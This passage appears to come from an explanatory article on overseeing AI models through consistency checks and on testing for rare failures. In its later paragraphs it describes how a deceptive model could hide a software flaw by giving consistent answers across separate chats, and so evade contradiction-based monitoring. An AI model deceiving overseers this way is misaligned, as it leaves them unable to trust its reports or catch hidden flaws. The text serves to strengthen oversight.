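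A good result on one wording therefore supports only a narrow conclusion. Testers should try many wordings and report the worst result as well as the average, and they need many attempts to find rare failures. A model that does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts will pass a test of 20 attempts 98% of the time. In a million uses, it will do something dangerous about 1,000 times.

### How contradictions help overseers

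Contradictions are useful to someone supervising a system that knows more than she does. Suppose an engineer asks a model how likely a new type of valve is to fail within a year, and it answers 2%. In a separate chat, it gives the valve a 90% chance of lasting the year. The two probabilities should add up to 100% but add up to only 92%, so at least one must be off by 4 percentage points or more, and the engineer knows she needs a better estimate before she installs the valve.

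The same approach found blunders by a superhuman chess engine and faults in forecasts before the predicted events had happened. It works because comparing two answers is often much easier than producing a correct one.

This works best when the overseer asks the questions in separate chats. Filbry and colleagues found that when a model can see its earlier answers, it can make the next one fit them. The numbers then agree, but the original mistake may still be there.

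A consistent deceiver would pass all of these checks. Suppose a model has hidden a flaw in some software and is trying to keep it hidden. It can consistently say that the software is safe, deny that it is unsafe, give a 1% chance of a break-in and a 99% chance of none, and recommend releasing the software. Questioning the model in separate chats may not expose the deception either, because the model only has to answer every question as an honest model would if the flaw did not exist.

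A deceptive model is most likely to be caught when it lies about facts the overseer can check herself. If it hides a security flaw in software she runs, a break-in would expose the lie, however consistent the model's answers were. She can also ask about details that would be different if the flaw existed, such as what a particular line of code does, and compare the answers with the code. A model that lies about more of these details has more chances to slip, but a small lie about something nobody checks may never be discovered.

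Developers could also weaken this kind of oversight by accident. If they penalise a model whenever its answers conflict, it may learn to correct its mistakes or to repeat them consistently. Dragonevskiy's small-scale experiments produced both outcomes, and in some runs the answers became more coherent but less accurate. If the model learned to repeat its mistakes, an overseer who relied on contradictions to find errors would see fewer warnings, even though the model was no more reliable. One precaution is to keep some consistency checks out of training and to test the model's answers against known facts as well as against each other.
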